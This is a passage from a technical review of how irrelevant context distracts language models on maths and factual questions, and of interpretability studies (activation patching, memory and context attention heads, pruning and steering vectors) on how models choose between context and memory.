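| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |

The paper's headline drop of up to 65% is in percentage points and seems to be measured from Phi-3-mini's score of 83.7% on the original GSM8K problems.

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning. On this account, the interference comes from a remembered procedure rather than a remembered fact. Many school problems mention a few items of a different kind that the pupil is meant to subtract, which would explain why the model subtracts the small kiwis too.

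*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a replication published on the forum LessWrong, disputes this, arguing that a model may reasonably assume that a detail matters, since there would otherwise be little reason to mention it. The original clauses were never made public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 problems. These lowered accuracy by almost as much as the originals had. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were irrelevant and kept only 117. On those, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 percentage points. A sample of 117 is too small to rule out a drop of a few points, but large enough to rule out one of 30.

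The filter was right to reject some clauses, such as one stating that three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers, which could well change the score. But it also removed a clause about what a bag used to contain last season, while keeping one about unpaid days off in an earlier month. Neither affects a question about the present. The filter is also partly circular, because a language model that tends to treat irrelevant details as important will label them ambiguous, which removes the items on which similar models fail. A second model kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the two models' selections agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.32), but the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either selection.

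The original examples also vary in how strongly their wording suggests that the added detail matters. In one, a shopper buys goods at stated prices and the question is how much to pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. That is a mistake, since the prices given are this year's, but "assuming that" does suggest that the reader should use what follows, and the kiwi clause has no such wording.

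Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave models eight worked examples in which the right solution ignored an irrelevant clause. Llama 3 8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. If those models had only misjudged what the questioner wanted, the examples should have helped. This is some evidence that small models from 2024 reasoned poorly. Misreading is a more convincing explanation for the newer models' errors, but having people solve the same problems would be a better check than asking another model. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information also made some children and adults less accurate.

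### How large the effect is now

Irrelevant details still clearly lower accuracy on harder problems. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and added to each a passage, typically 37 words long, that looks relevant but isn't needed. Thirty-eight models answered each problem five times with the passage and five times without it. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 7 to 18), about a fifth of the 58.7% accuracy without it. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse, and accuracy fell about as much in models that reason by default as in models that cannot reason. The models also tended to rate a problem as easier when it contained the passage.

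This design deals well with randomness and differences in difficulty because it compares each problem with itself. It doesn't show whether a reader could reasonably misread the passages. Akimitsu keeps the problems private to keep them out of training data, so other researchers have to request them to check for this.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added text that is harder to mistake for part of the problem: a random document, a random chat history, or a passage that a language model had written to resemble the question. The table gives accuracy in percent with nothing added, then with each of these in order. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

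| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 / 81.3 / 83.3 / 83.2 | 84.4 / 72.0 / 72.0 / 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0 / 69.8 / 69.3 / 41.4 | 81.6 / 76.5 / 76.7 / 76.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 / 86.7 / 85.4 / 90.0 | 78.2 / 75.3 / 65.9 / 73.2 |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so most of the drops there amount to one or two problems. Gemini's loss of about 12 points on GPQA when a random document was added is more striking, because the document was clearly not part of the question.

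The paper's abstract reports drops of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models. The 80% drop occurred in a small 8B model, and its size depends on how Lee and colleagues averaged 11 tests. They used the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down. One of the model's scores fell to 0.8%, and its average fell from 32.4 to 6.3. With an arithmetic mean, the average would have fallen from 48.5 to 26.8, or about 45%.

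Accuracy losses in Bangla tests are in the same range or higher. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy when problems included two irrelevant details. In *DAGGER* (2026), reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points, while some standard models lost up to 40.7. The reasoning models used about five times as many tokens. Their greater robustness conflicts with Akimitsu's result. The difference may come from the problems or from the models, since *DAGGER* compares reasoning models with fairly weak standard ones.

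Training can make models less easily distracted by irrelevant details. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated problems from graphs of quantities, which let them control exactly which quantities the answer depended on. Models trained on problems with strong distractors did better, including on problems unlike those in training.

Adding clearly irrelevant clauses to school problems barely lowers the accuracy of models from 2025 and early 2026, but irrelevant details lower it by 10 to 20 points on some harder or less familiar material. Newer models may well lose less.

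### Unrelated passages and known facts

An irrelevant passage can stop a model from giving a factual answer it would otherwise give from memory. Xie and colleagues took PopQA questions that the models had already answered from memory. They then added passages that a search system ranked as similar but that didn't mention the subject of the question. The table shows the answers in percent.

| Model | Irrelevant passages | From memory | From the passage | "Uncertain" |
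|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1 | 9.8 | 18.2 | 72.0 |
| ChatGPT | 3 | 5.9 | 10.6 | 83.5 |
| Llama2-7B | 1 | 6.3 | 92.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama2-7B | 3 | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.7 |

Both models almost stopped answering from memory, but in different ways. The memorisation ratio would not reflect this. It would be 100% for both models, because no passage supported a substitute answer.

*Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that models disregard their trained answers in "more than 60%" of cases. This figure is for scientific knowledge only, and it covers context in general, including passages that contradict the model or supply part of the answer. With irrelevant passages and common-sense questions, the GPT and Llama models were up to 80% accurate. The paper is nevertheless the usual source for a more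 general claim. Jeripity Venkata cites it as showing that unrelated context makes models disregard their trained answers in over 60% of cases, across six models and three domains of knowledge.

The paper's results for irrelevant passages and PopQA questions are more useful. The models had answered all of these questions correctly beforehand. The table shows the percentage of questions for which they chose "unknown" under three instructions. The first told them to combine the information with their own knowledge, the second added that the information was insufficient, and the third told them to write down what they knew before answering.

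| Model | Combine | Insufficient | Write down first |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 6.12 | 6.12 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 50.38 | 13.46 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.14 | 27.36 | 2.33 |
| Qwen2-7B | 80.59 | 41.82 | 4.57 |

### Lost knowledge or obedience

"Lost" knowledge can only mean stored knowledge that the model fails to use. ChatGPT's 72.0% isn't good evidence even of that, because Xie and colleagues told the models to answer according to the given information. They also regard abstaining as the right response when no passage supports an answer. Llama2-7B's answers are harder to defend, because neither the passage nor the model's memory supported them.

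Obedience to instructions is a weaker explanation for the results of the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, because even their mildest instruction asked for the model's own knowledge. GPT-4o still chose "unknown" half the time. A different instruction reduced that to 0.53%. The model had therefore probably treated the passage as the place to look for the answer, and could usually answer once told otherwise.

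A model that answers "unknown" less often may be guessing some of its answers. Each question had three options: the correct answer, a random one of the same type, and "unknown". A model that avoids "unknown" therefore has an even chance of guessing right. Most models reached about 80% accuracy under the stronger instructions, but they could have done so by recalling 60% of the answers and guessing the rest. Asking for a written answer would remove this ambiguity.

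Irrelevant text does much less harm when the answer is in the prompt. In another test by Cheng and colleagues, the prompt supplied a fact that the models needed but had not learned. Adding one to four irrelevant facts lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy only from 79.8% to 78.8%, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose slightly. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B lost about 6 points. The larger models could pick out the relevant fact, so their trouble with irrelevant passages was mainly in setting the passage aside and answering from memory.

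### Subtracting the effect of irrelevant text

If a model stops giving its original answer in any test with contradicting passages, the contradiction may be responsible, but an unrelated passage might have had the same effect. Jeripity Venkata calls the effect of an unrelated passage a suppression baseline and expects it in every kind of conflict, although his own experiment had no condition with an irrelevant passage.

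Suppose two models each answer 200 questions that they have answered correctly before. The counts are invented.

| Model and passage | Original answer | Substitute answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, no passage | 196 | 0 | 4 |
| Model A, irrelevant | 150 | 2 | 48 |
| Model A, contradicting | 40 | 140 | 20 |
| Model B, no passage | 196 | 0 | 4 |
| Model B, irrelevant | 60 | 2 | 138 |
| Model B, contradicting | 40 | 140 | 20 |

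With the contradicting passage, the models look identical. Both have a memorisation ratio of 40 / 180, or 22%, and both gave 156 fewer original answers than without a passage. But the irrelevant passage alone cost Model A 46 original answers and Model B 136. The share that the contradiction adds is

- Model A: (150 − 40) / 200 = 55 percentage points
- Model B: (60 − 40) / 200 = 10 percentage points

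Most of the substitute answers Model A gave after the contradiction replaced answers from memory. Model B had largely stopped answering from memory as soon as it received any passage, and most of its substitute answers replaced answers in the "neither" column.

Comparing the conditions question by question is better still. Suppose that Model A kept its original answer on 150 questions when given the irrelevant passage, and that the contradicting passage changed 112 of these answers to the substitute. Then the contradiction changed about 75% of the answers that the irrelevant passage had left unchanged.

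The control passage should match the contradicting one in length, style and position, and contain a name the model could copy. The instruction should stay the same. A passage on France declaring war on Prussia in 1870 would work for the question about whom the United States fought in the First World War. If a model answers "Prussia", it is copying whatever country the passage names, so its answer of "Taiwan" to the edited passage is weak evidence that it accepted a contradiction.

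The effect of an irrelevant passage in one condition can't be subtracted from the results in every other. An irrelevant passage on its own nearly stopped models from answering from memory. But when Xie and colleagues added one to a pair of passages, one supporting the original answer and one supporting a substitute, memory did not weaken relative to the substitute. The memorisation ratio rose from 43.0% to 48.4% for ChatGPT and from 58.4% to 65.4% for Llama2-7B. Each conflict condition therefore needs its own control, with the same number of passages and the same support for memory.

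## Locating the choice between context and memory inside the network

The tests described so far compare the text a model receives with the answer it gives. If the model is open, researchers can also inspect the numbers it computes in between. An original prompt and an edited version that differs by one word work well for this, because every difference between the two computations comes from that word.

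### Patching one run into another

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token, the network keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, and every layer adds something to it:

vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention output comes from several heads, each of which copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. A feed-forward layer works on one token at a time and can add stored facts about it. After the last layer, the network converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

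A component's activations are the numbers it produces for a particular prompt. In activation patching, researchers run the network on two prompts and insert an activation from one run into the other. If the answer changes, the inserted activation carried information that can affect the answer.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, use a variant called path patching. Their prompts state a false capital, as in "The capital of France is Rome", and then ask for the capital. To measure how much one attention head contributes to the answer "Rome", they proceed as follows:

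1. They run the model on this prompt and record the output of every head.
2. They replace "Rome" with a placeholder for an unknown word, run the model again and record the outputs.
3. They run the first prompt once more. The head under study gets its output from step 2, while all the others keep theirs from step 1, so that later heads cannot react to the change.

The head's score is the amount by which P(Rome) − P(Paris) falls. Suppose that the probabilities are 0.60 for Rome and 0.30 for Paris before the patch, and 0.40 and 0.45 after it. The score is

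(0.60 − 0.30) − (0.40 − 0.45) = 0.35

so the head was supporting "Rome". A negative score would mean that it was supporting "Paris".

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), which studies prompts that redefine a familiar word, reports patching results as a share of the gap between the two prompts:

R = (M_patched − M_conflict) / (M_neutral − M_conflict)

Here M is one answer's lead over the other. In the invented example, Paris trails by 0.30 before the patch (M = −0.30) and leads by 0.05 after it. If it leads by 0.40 with the placeholder, then R = 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.5, so patching this one head closes half the gap.

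A high R does not always show where the model chose between "Rome" and "Paris". Patching the vector at "Rome" in an early layer will restore "Paris" because it is almost the same as deleting "Rome" from the prompt. Comparing paired prompts can also miss parts of the network that the task depends on but that work the same way for both prompts. *APP* (2025) gives the example of heads that always attend to the preceding token.

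### Heads that favour memory or context

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for such heads without patching. Since every component adds to the same vector, they could isolate one head's contribution and calculate how much more it promoted "Warsaw" than "London" after the sentence "The capital of Poland is London". Among the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B, they picked out a "memory head", which promotes the memorised capital, and an "in-context head", which promotes the capital in the prompt.

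They then multiplied the memory head's output by −0.7 and ran the model on 62,992 combinations of countries and false capitals. The model gave the false capital in 86.2% of answers, up from 26%, and the memorised one in 4%, down from 43%. The intervention did more than replace memorised capitals with false ones, because at least 21 points of the rise in false capitals came from answers that had previously named neither city.

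A factor of zero would have switched the head off. The negative factor made it suppress the answers it normally supports, so the result doesn't show how the model would behave without the head. Strengthening memory was also much harder than weakening it. Scaling up the same head raised the share of memorised capitals only from 43% to 50%, possibly because feed-forward layers hold much of the relevant knowledge.

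The head also seems more specialised than its name suggests, since the words it promotes most strongly are mostly geographical. When Yu and colleagues tested the same change on CounterFact, a dataset that also covers products, people and dates, the model gave fewer answers from either source and more invalid ones.

Jin and colleagues traced the flow of information in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1,200 attention heads. When the model was going to answer from memory, stopping the last token from attending to the false capital in the prompt made the true capital more likely. Stopping it from attending to the country's name in the same sentence made the true capital less likely, so the model was using part of the contradicting sentence to recall its own answer.

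When the prompt contained both a true and a false sentence, GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6% of the time, but it now copied the answer from the true sentence instead of recalling it. This complicates the "confirmation bias" that Xie and colleagues reported when models were given passages supporting each answer, because memory may influence which passage a model follows even if the answer comes from the text.

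Jin and colleagues then pruned the heads that worked against whichever source they wanted the model to use, by setting those heads' output to zero. The table shows the percentage of answers that came from memory and from the context.

| Model | Unchanged | Pruned to favour memory | Pruned to favour context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2 / 40.8 | 97.9 / 0.6 | 27.5 / 68.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.5 / 62.5 | 93.3 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 99.3 |
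| Llama2-7B | 46.3 / 53.7 | 98.1 / 1.2 | 1.6 / 97.4 |

Averaged over eight models, pruning raised the use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7% and the use of context from 50.3% to 88.8%. Pruning the heads found with the capital-city prompts also had some effect on other facts. For official languages, it raised Llama2-7B's use of memory from 18.8% to 73.7%. For another set of questions, about countries, it raised GPT-2 XL's use of memory only from 37.2% to 50.9%.

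Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test what else the pruned heads do. Their method also requires someone to decide whether to steer the model toward the context or toward its memory. *CUB* (2025), a benchmark that re-implements the method, tunes the number of pruned heads separately for each dataset and each direction.

### When a memory head changes sides

Both studies identified their heads with a single false sentence. Jin and colleagues found that pruning the same heads also worked when GPT-3.5 had rewritten that sentence as a document. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* tests whether heads keep their roles when the contradiction takes another form. Its data, which later work calls ParaConflict, cover six kinds of fact, such as capitals, athletes' sports and company headquarters. Each fact is tested with a plain prompt, a prompt preceded by one false sentence,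 and a prompt preceded by a paragraph elaborating the false claim. The paragraph about France, for instance, describes Beijing as the country's capital and a popular destination for visitors.

The researchers removed attention heads from Gemma-2b one at a time. The table covers the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false capital in the single-sentence version. For each head, it shows how much the probabilities of the false and true capitals changed, in percentage points.

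| Head removed | False capital: one sentence / paragraph | True capital: one sentence / paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 / +4 | −3 / −3 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 / +8 | −4 / −4 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 / −17 | −8 / +9 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 / −13 | −3 / +7 |

With one false sentence, all four are memory heads in the sense of Yu and colleagues, because removing them favors the false capital. The paper calls them context heads, after the effect of removing them. With the paragraph, the last two support the false capital. A label assigned with one kind of prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

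This is less surprising given that a transformer head operates on whatever the earlier layers have produced. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head that seems to amplify whichever answer is already strong. The same operation would then amplify the answer from memory in one prompt and the answer from context in another. That may not be what happened in Gemma, which rarely gave the true capital in either version.

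There are two reasons for caution. First, the conflict changes considerably, though Fouilhé and colleagues summarise the finding as heads switching roles when it changes slightly. The paragraph is about 120 tokens long, repeats the false answer several times and adds a separate question. Second, the true capital had a probability of only 0.03 with the paragraph, so almost any damage to the network could have raised it. Removing nearly any layer's attention or feed-forward component did raise it, whereas removal nearly always lowered it on plain prompts, where the true capital was already very likely. Still, two of the four heads kept their direction, so general damage can't explain the whole pattern.

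Interventions also interfered with each other. Removing the most helpful head raised the true capital's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

The paper explains this with a simplified network of two heads. The first finds the relevant place in the text, and the second either copies the answer from there or recalls a stored fact. Without the first head, the second recalls the stored fact. Removing both heads because each seemed to support the context also removes the network's ability to recall that fact.

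The proposed remedy, JuICE, uses only heads whose effect has the same direction in every version. It runs the model once to save the outputs of these heads, then runs it again and adds scaled copies of the saved outputs. Because the outputs are saved before anything is changed, a change to one head does not alter what is added at the next. The table shows the percentage of true answers with no conflict, with one false sentence and with a false paragraph, averaged over the six kinds of fact.

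| Method | Gemma-2b | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78.1 / 11.3 / 0.2 | 82.5 / 25.9 / 0.2 |
| Pruning (Jin and colleagues) | 61.2 / 41.1 / 42.4 | 80.6 / 82.0 / 54.5 |
| JuICE | 79.1 / 75.3 / 73.4 | 82.2 / 82.5 / 83.0 |

Pruning lowered Gemma's score by 17 points on prompts with no conflict, a kind of side effect Jin and colleagues had not tested for. JuICE avoided this drop, so some heads evidently have an effect consistent enough to be useful, at least across these three versions.

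### The same false sentence in other wordings

In September 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the behavioural part of Yu and colleagues' study, without the interventions on attention heads, on 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their results make a fixed balance between memory and context look even less likely.

After the same false sentence, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital if the prompt continued with a question and a space for the answer. It gave the memorised capital 71.0% of the time if the prompt continued with "The capital of [country] is", and 95.0% of the time if that continuation began with "Of course". Inserting a passage about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's use of the context from 29% to 93%, but lowered context use in several Qwen3 and Ministral models.

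They also used the logit lens, which applies the network's final step to the vectors of earlier layers to see which answer each would give. In every model family, a clear preference for one answer emerged only in the second half of the layers. This agrees with Jin and colleagues, who found that late attention heads bring the competing answers to the last token. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) reports that, in GPT-2's early layers, the true answer is stronger at the subject of the sentence and the false one at the false word. *Where Knowledge Collides* also traces conflicts within a model's memory to the last few layers. The heads involved vary by model, however, and the paper suggests that no single universal circuit handles these conflicts.

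The model may make the choice before the late layers, but represent it in a form that the final step cannot yet translate into words.

### Validity and plausibility as directions

Models also tend to reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, from October 2025, looks for the cause in the vector at the last token before the answer. For each layer, the researchers compute

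v_validity = mean vector before "valid" answers − mean vector before "invalid" answers

They compute v_plausibility in the same way from a task in which the model judges whether a conclusion is true. They then measure the cosine similarity between the validity and plausibility vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. Vectors for two other yes-or-no concepts had similarities to the validity vector of only −0.17 to 0.13.

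The next step was steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. In some late layers, adding or subtracting the plausibility vector reversed most validity judgements, and the validity vector did the same to judgements of truth. The two judgements therefore share something in the activations that can change either answer.

It is less clear that the vectors overlap because the model confuses logic with belief. "Valid" and "true" are both words of approval, and the vectors come from late layers, just before the model produces one of them. Some of the overlap may reflect only a choice between a favourable and an unfavourable word.

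Models whose validity and plausibility vectors were more similar also showed more bias, but the method may produce part of this correlation. The researchers group the arguments by the model's answers rather than the correct labels. If a model is biased, its "valid" group contains more arguments with believable conclusions, which makes the validity vector more similar to the plausibility vector. Step-by-step prompting greatly reduced the bias without significantly changing the similarity, so similarity alone does not determine how biased the answers are.

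### Steering the two apart

The researchers measure the bias as a content effect, the average of two gaps in accuracy:

CE = ½ · [(valid, believable − valid, unbelievable) + (invalid, unbelievable − invalid, believable)]

For Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect is ½ · [(100.0 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)], or 34.8 percentage points. Adding a vector pointing from the average activation in the truth task to the average in the validity task reduced the effect to 7.2 points, but raised accuracy only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made nearly as many errors as before, but they depended less on believability. For Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 21.3 to 4.3 points and accuracy reportedly rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. The 96.7% figure is identical to the model's accuracy with step-by-step prompting, so it may be a copying error.

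Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, built their steering vector from the difference between activations before correct and incorrect answers. The table shows results for four of their eight models, prompted without worked examples and steered at the most successful strength. Their measure of the content effect also includes differences in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, so the figures can't be compared with those above.

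| Model | Accuracy (%) | Content effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2 → 73.6 | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 → 85.1 | 30.8 → 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0 → 83.3 | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.9 → 89.9 | 5.4 → 1.0 |

The paper's headline improvement of 777% is in the ratio of accuracy to content effect, which grows very large as the content effect approaches zero. Gemma's ratio improved fourfold even though its accuracy fell slightly.

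Steering at a fixed strength did not help two models with 3 billion parameters. For these, Valentino and colleagues compared each new argument's activations with those of labelled examples, used the closest examples to predict whether the argument was valid, and steered the model towards that answer. Accuracy in Llama 3.2 3B rose from 77.8% to 92.6%. This suggests that the model's activations contain information about validity that it does not fully use when answering. But much of the improvement may come from the added classifier, which learned from correct labels.

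*Abstract Activation Spaces* trains small networks to convert the activations for an argument about flowers and water into those for the same argument about X and Y. Across six models, a score that combines accuracy with freedom from bias rose from 58.1 to 97.0 in English. However, the steered models were also 4% to 17% more accurate than the unsteered ones on the X-and-Y arguments. Removing distracting content cannot explain that gain, because those arguments contain none. The small networks were trained on correctly answered examples sorted by validity, so they may themselves have learned to recognise valid arguments.

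Steering has side effects. Valentino and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Steering raised it by 2% to 4% in the Llama and Qwen models they checked, but by 9% in English and 12% in Chinese for Gemma 2 9B. Gemma's accuracy on ProntoQA, another reasoning test, also fell from 62.2% to 52.2%, while the other two models improved slightly. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, steering hurt performance on factual questions more than on reasoning questions. This is expected because the method suppresses content, and it is a reason to turn steering off for tasks that require knowledge.

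### What an intervention proves

If changing a component changes the answer, the component can affect the answer, but it may not be what normally decides between context and memory. Many interventions use values that the network may never produce by itself, such as a head's output multiplied by −0.7. Yu and colleagues also found a second head that gave similar results when they altered it, although the words it promoted were harder to interpret. If altering either head can shift the model between context and memory, the experiments haven't shown that either one controls the choice. Nor does an unchanged answer after a component is removed show that the component normally plays no role, because other parts of the network can compensate for its loss.

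Patching between two ordinary runs would come closer to showing what normally determines whether the model follows the context or its memory. For example, Qwen3-14B gives different capitals after the same false sentence, depending on how the prompt continues. A researcher could copy one head's output, an activation the model produces naturally, from the "Of course" run into the question run. If this restored the memorised capital for most countries, that head would carry much of the difference between the two wordings, though the result would hold only for those wordings.

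The evidence on attention heads comes from open models with at most 13 billion parameters, mostly without instruction tuning. Later training can make a model rely on memory more or less. Fouilhé and colleagues found that it lowered the use of memory by an average of 12.7 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 in the Instruct versions of Ministral. The strongest current models are closed, so outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on them.

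Capital-city prompts are also an unusually easy case. On Natural Questions passages with swapped names, JuICE raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 38.7% to 58.4% in Gemma-2b and from 18.5% to 35.3% in Llama 3 8B. These gains are useful but far short of the near-total control that results on capital-city prompts suggest.

Most of these experiments examine a single prediction, the word that comes next. A model that reasons in writing makes hundreds of predictions before it answers, and everything it writes becomes part of its context. It might recall Warsaw in its first sentence and copy the name from there into its final answer. A researcher who tested only that last word would find heads that copy from the context, although the answer originally came from memory.
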